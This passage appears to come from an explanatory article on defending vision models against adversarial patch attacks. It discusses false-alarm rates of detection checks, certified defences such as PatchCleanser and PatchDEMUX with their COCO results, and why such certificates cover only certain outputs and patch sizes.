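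None of these studies measured false alarms on real but unusual scenes. They set or evaluated their thresholds on clean images from the same kind of dataset as the attacked ones, where most scenes are ordinary, so the false alarm rate on the road could be higher. A useful test would include photographs of fallen loads, carnival floats and vehicles carrying pictures of people, along with harmless stickers the same size as the patch.

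Because attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose 100 of a million images contain an attack. With the 10% false-alarm rate used in *ADC*, a check that catches 80% of ordinary attacks would raise 80 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. Requiring the alarm to persist over several frames would remove some of the false ones, but an unusual object that stays in view could still cause a false alarm.

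### Guarantees for one task at a time

Certified defences prove a limit on what any patch can do, so the guarantee also holds against adaptive attackers. PatchCleanser, a leading example for classifiers, covers parts of the image with a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of these masks, no single patch up to the assumed size can change the defended system's prediction.

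*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extended this to multi-label classifiers, which list all the kinds of object in an image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and tries to certify each answer. If an image contains a car, a dog, a person and a bicycle, and three of the four answers are certified, the system will find at least 75% of these classes under any allowed patch.

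On COCO, the defended system had an average precision of 85.3% on clean images, compared with 91.1% for an undefended one. Its certified average precision was 44.9%. The score under attack could be higher, but no patch within the assumed limits can push it below 44.9%, even if the attacker knows the defence in full. None of the consistency checks provides this kind of guarantee.

The guarantee covers only the output that the proof describes. For an ordinary classifier that is one label, and for Jacob and colleagues' system it is the number of classes correctly reported as present. A certificate that "car" stays on the list of classes present doesn't protect the car's box, outline or estimated distance, even if the same backbone produces them all. Segmentation needed its own certified defence. *MRCert* (2026), a paper on certifying images that may already contain a patch, lists that defence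 among earlier work.

The proof also holds only for patches up to a maximum size in the image, and a printed patch fills more of the image as the camera approaches. A patch that covers 1% of the image at 20 metres covers about 4% at 10 metres, so a certificate for patches of up to 2% would no longer apply.
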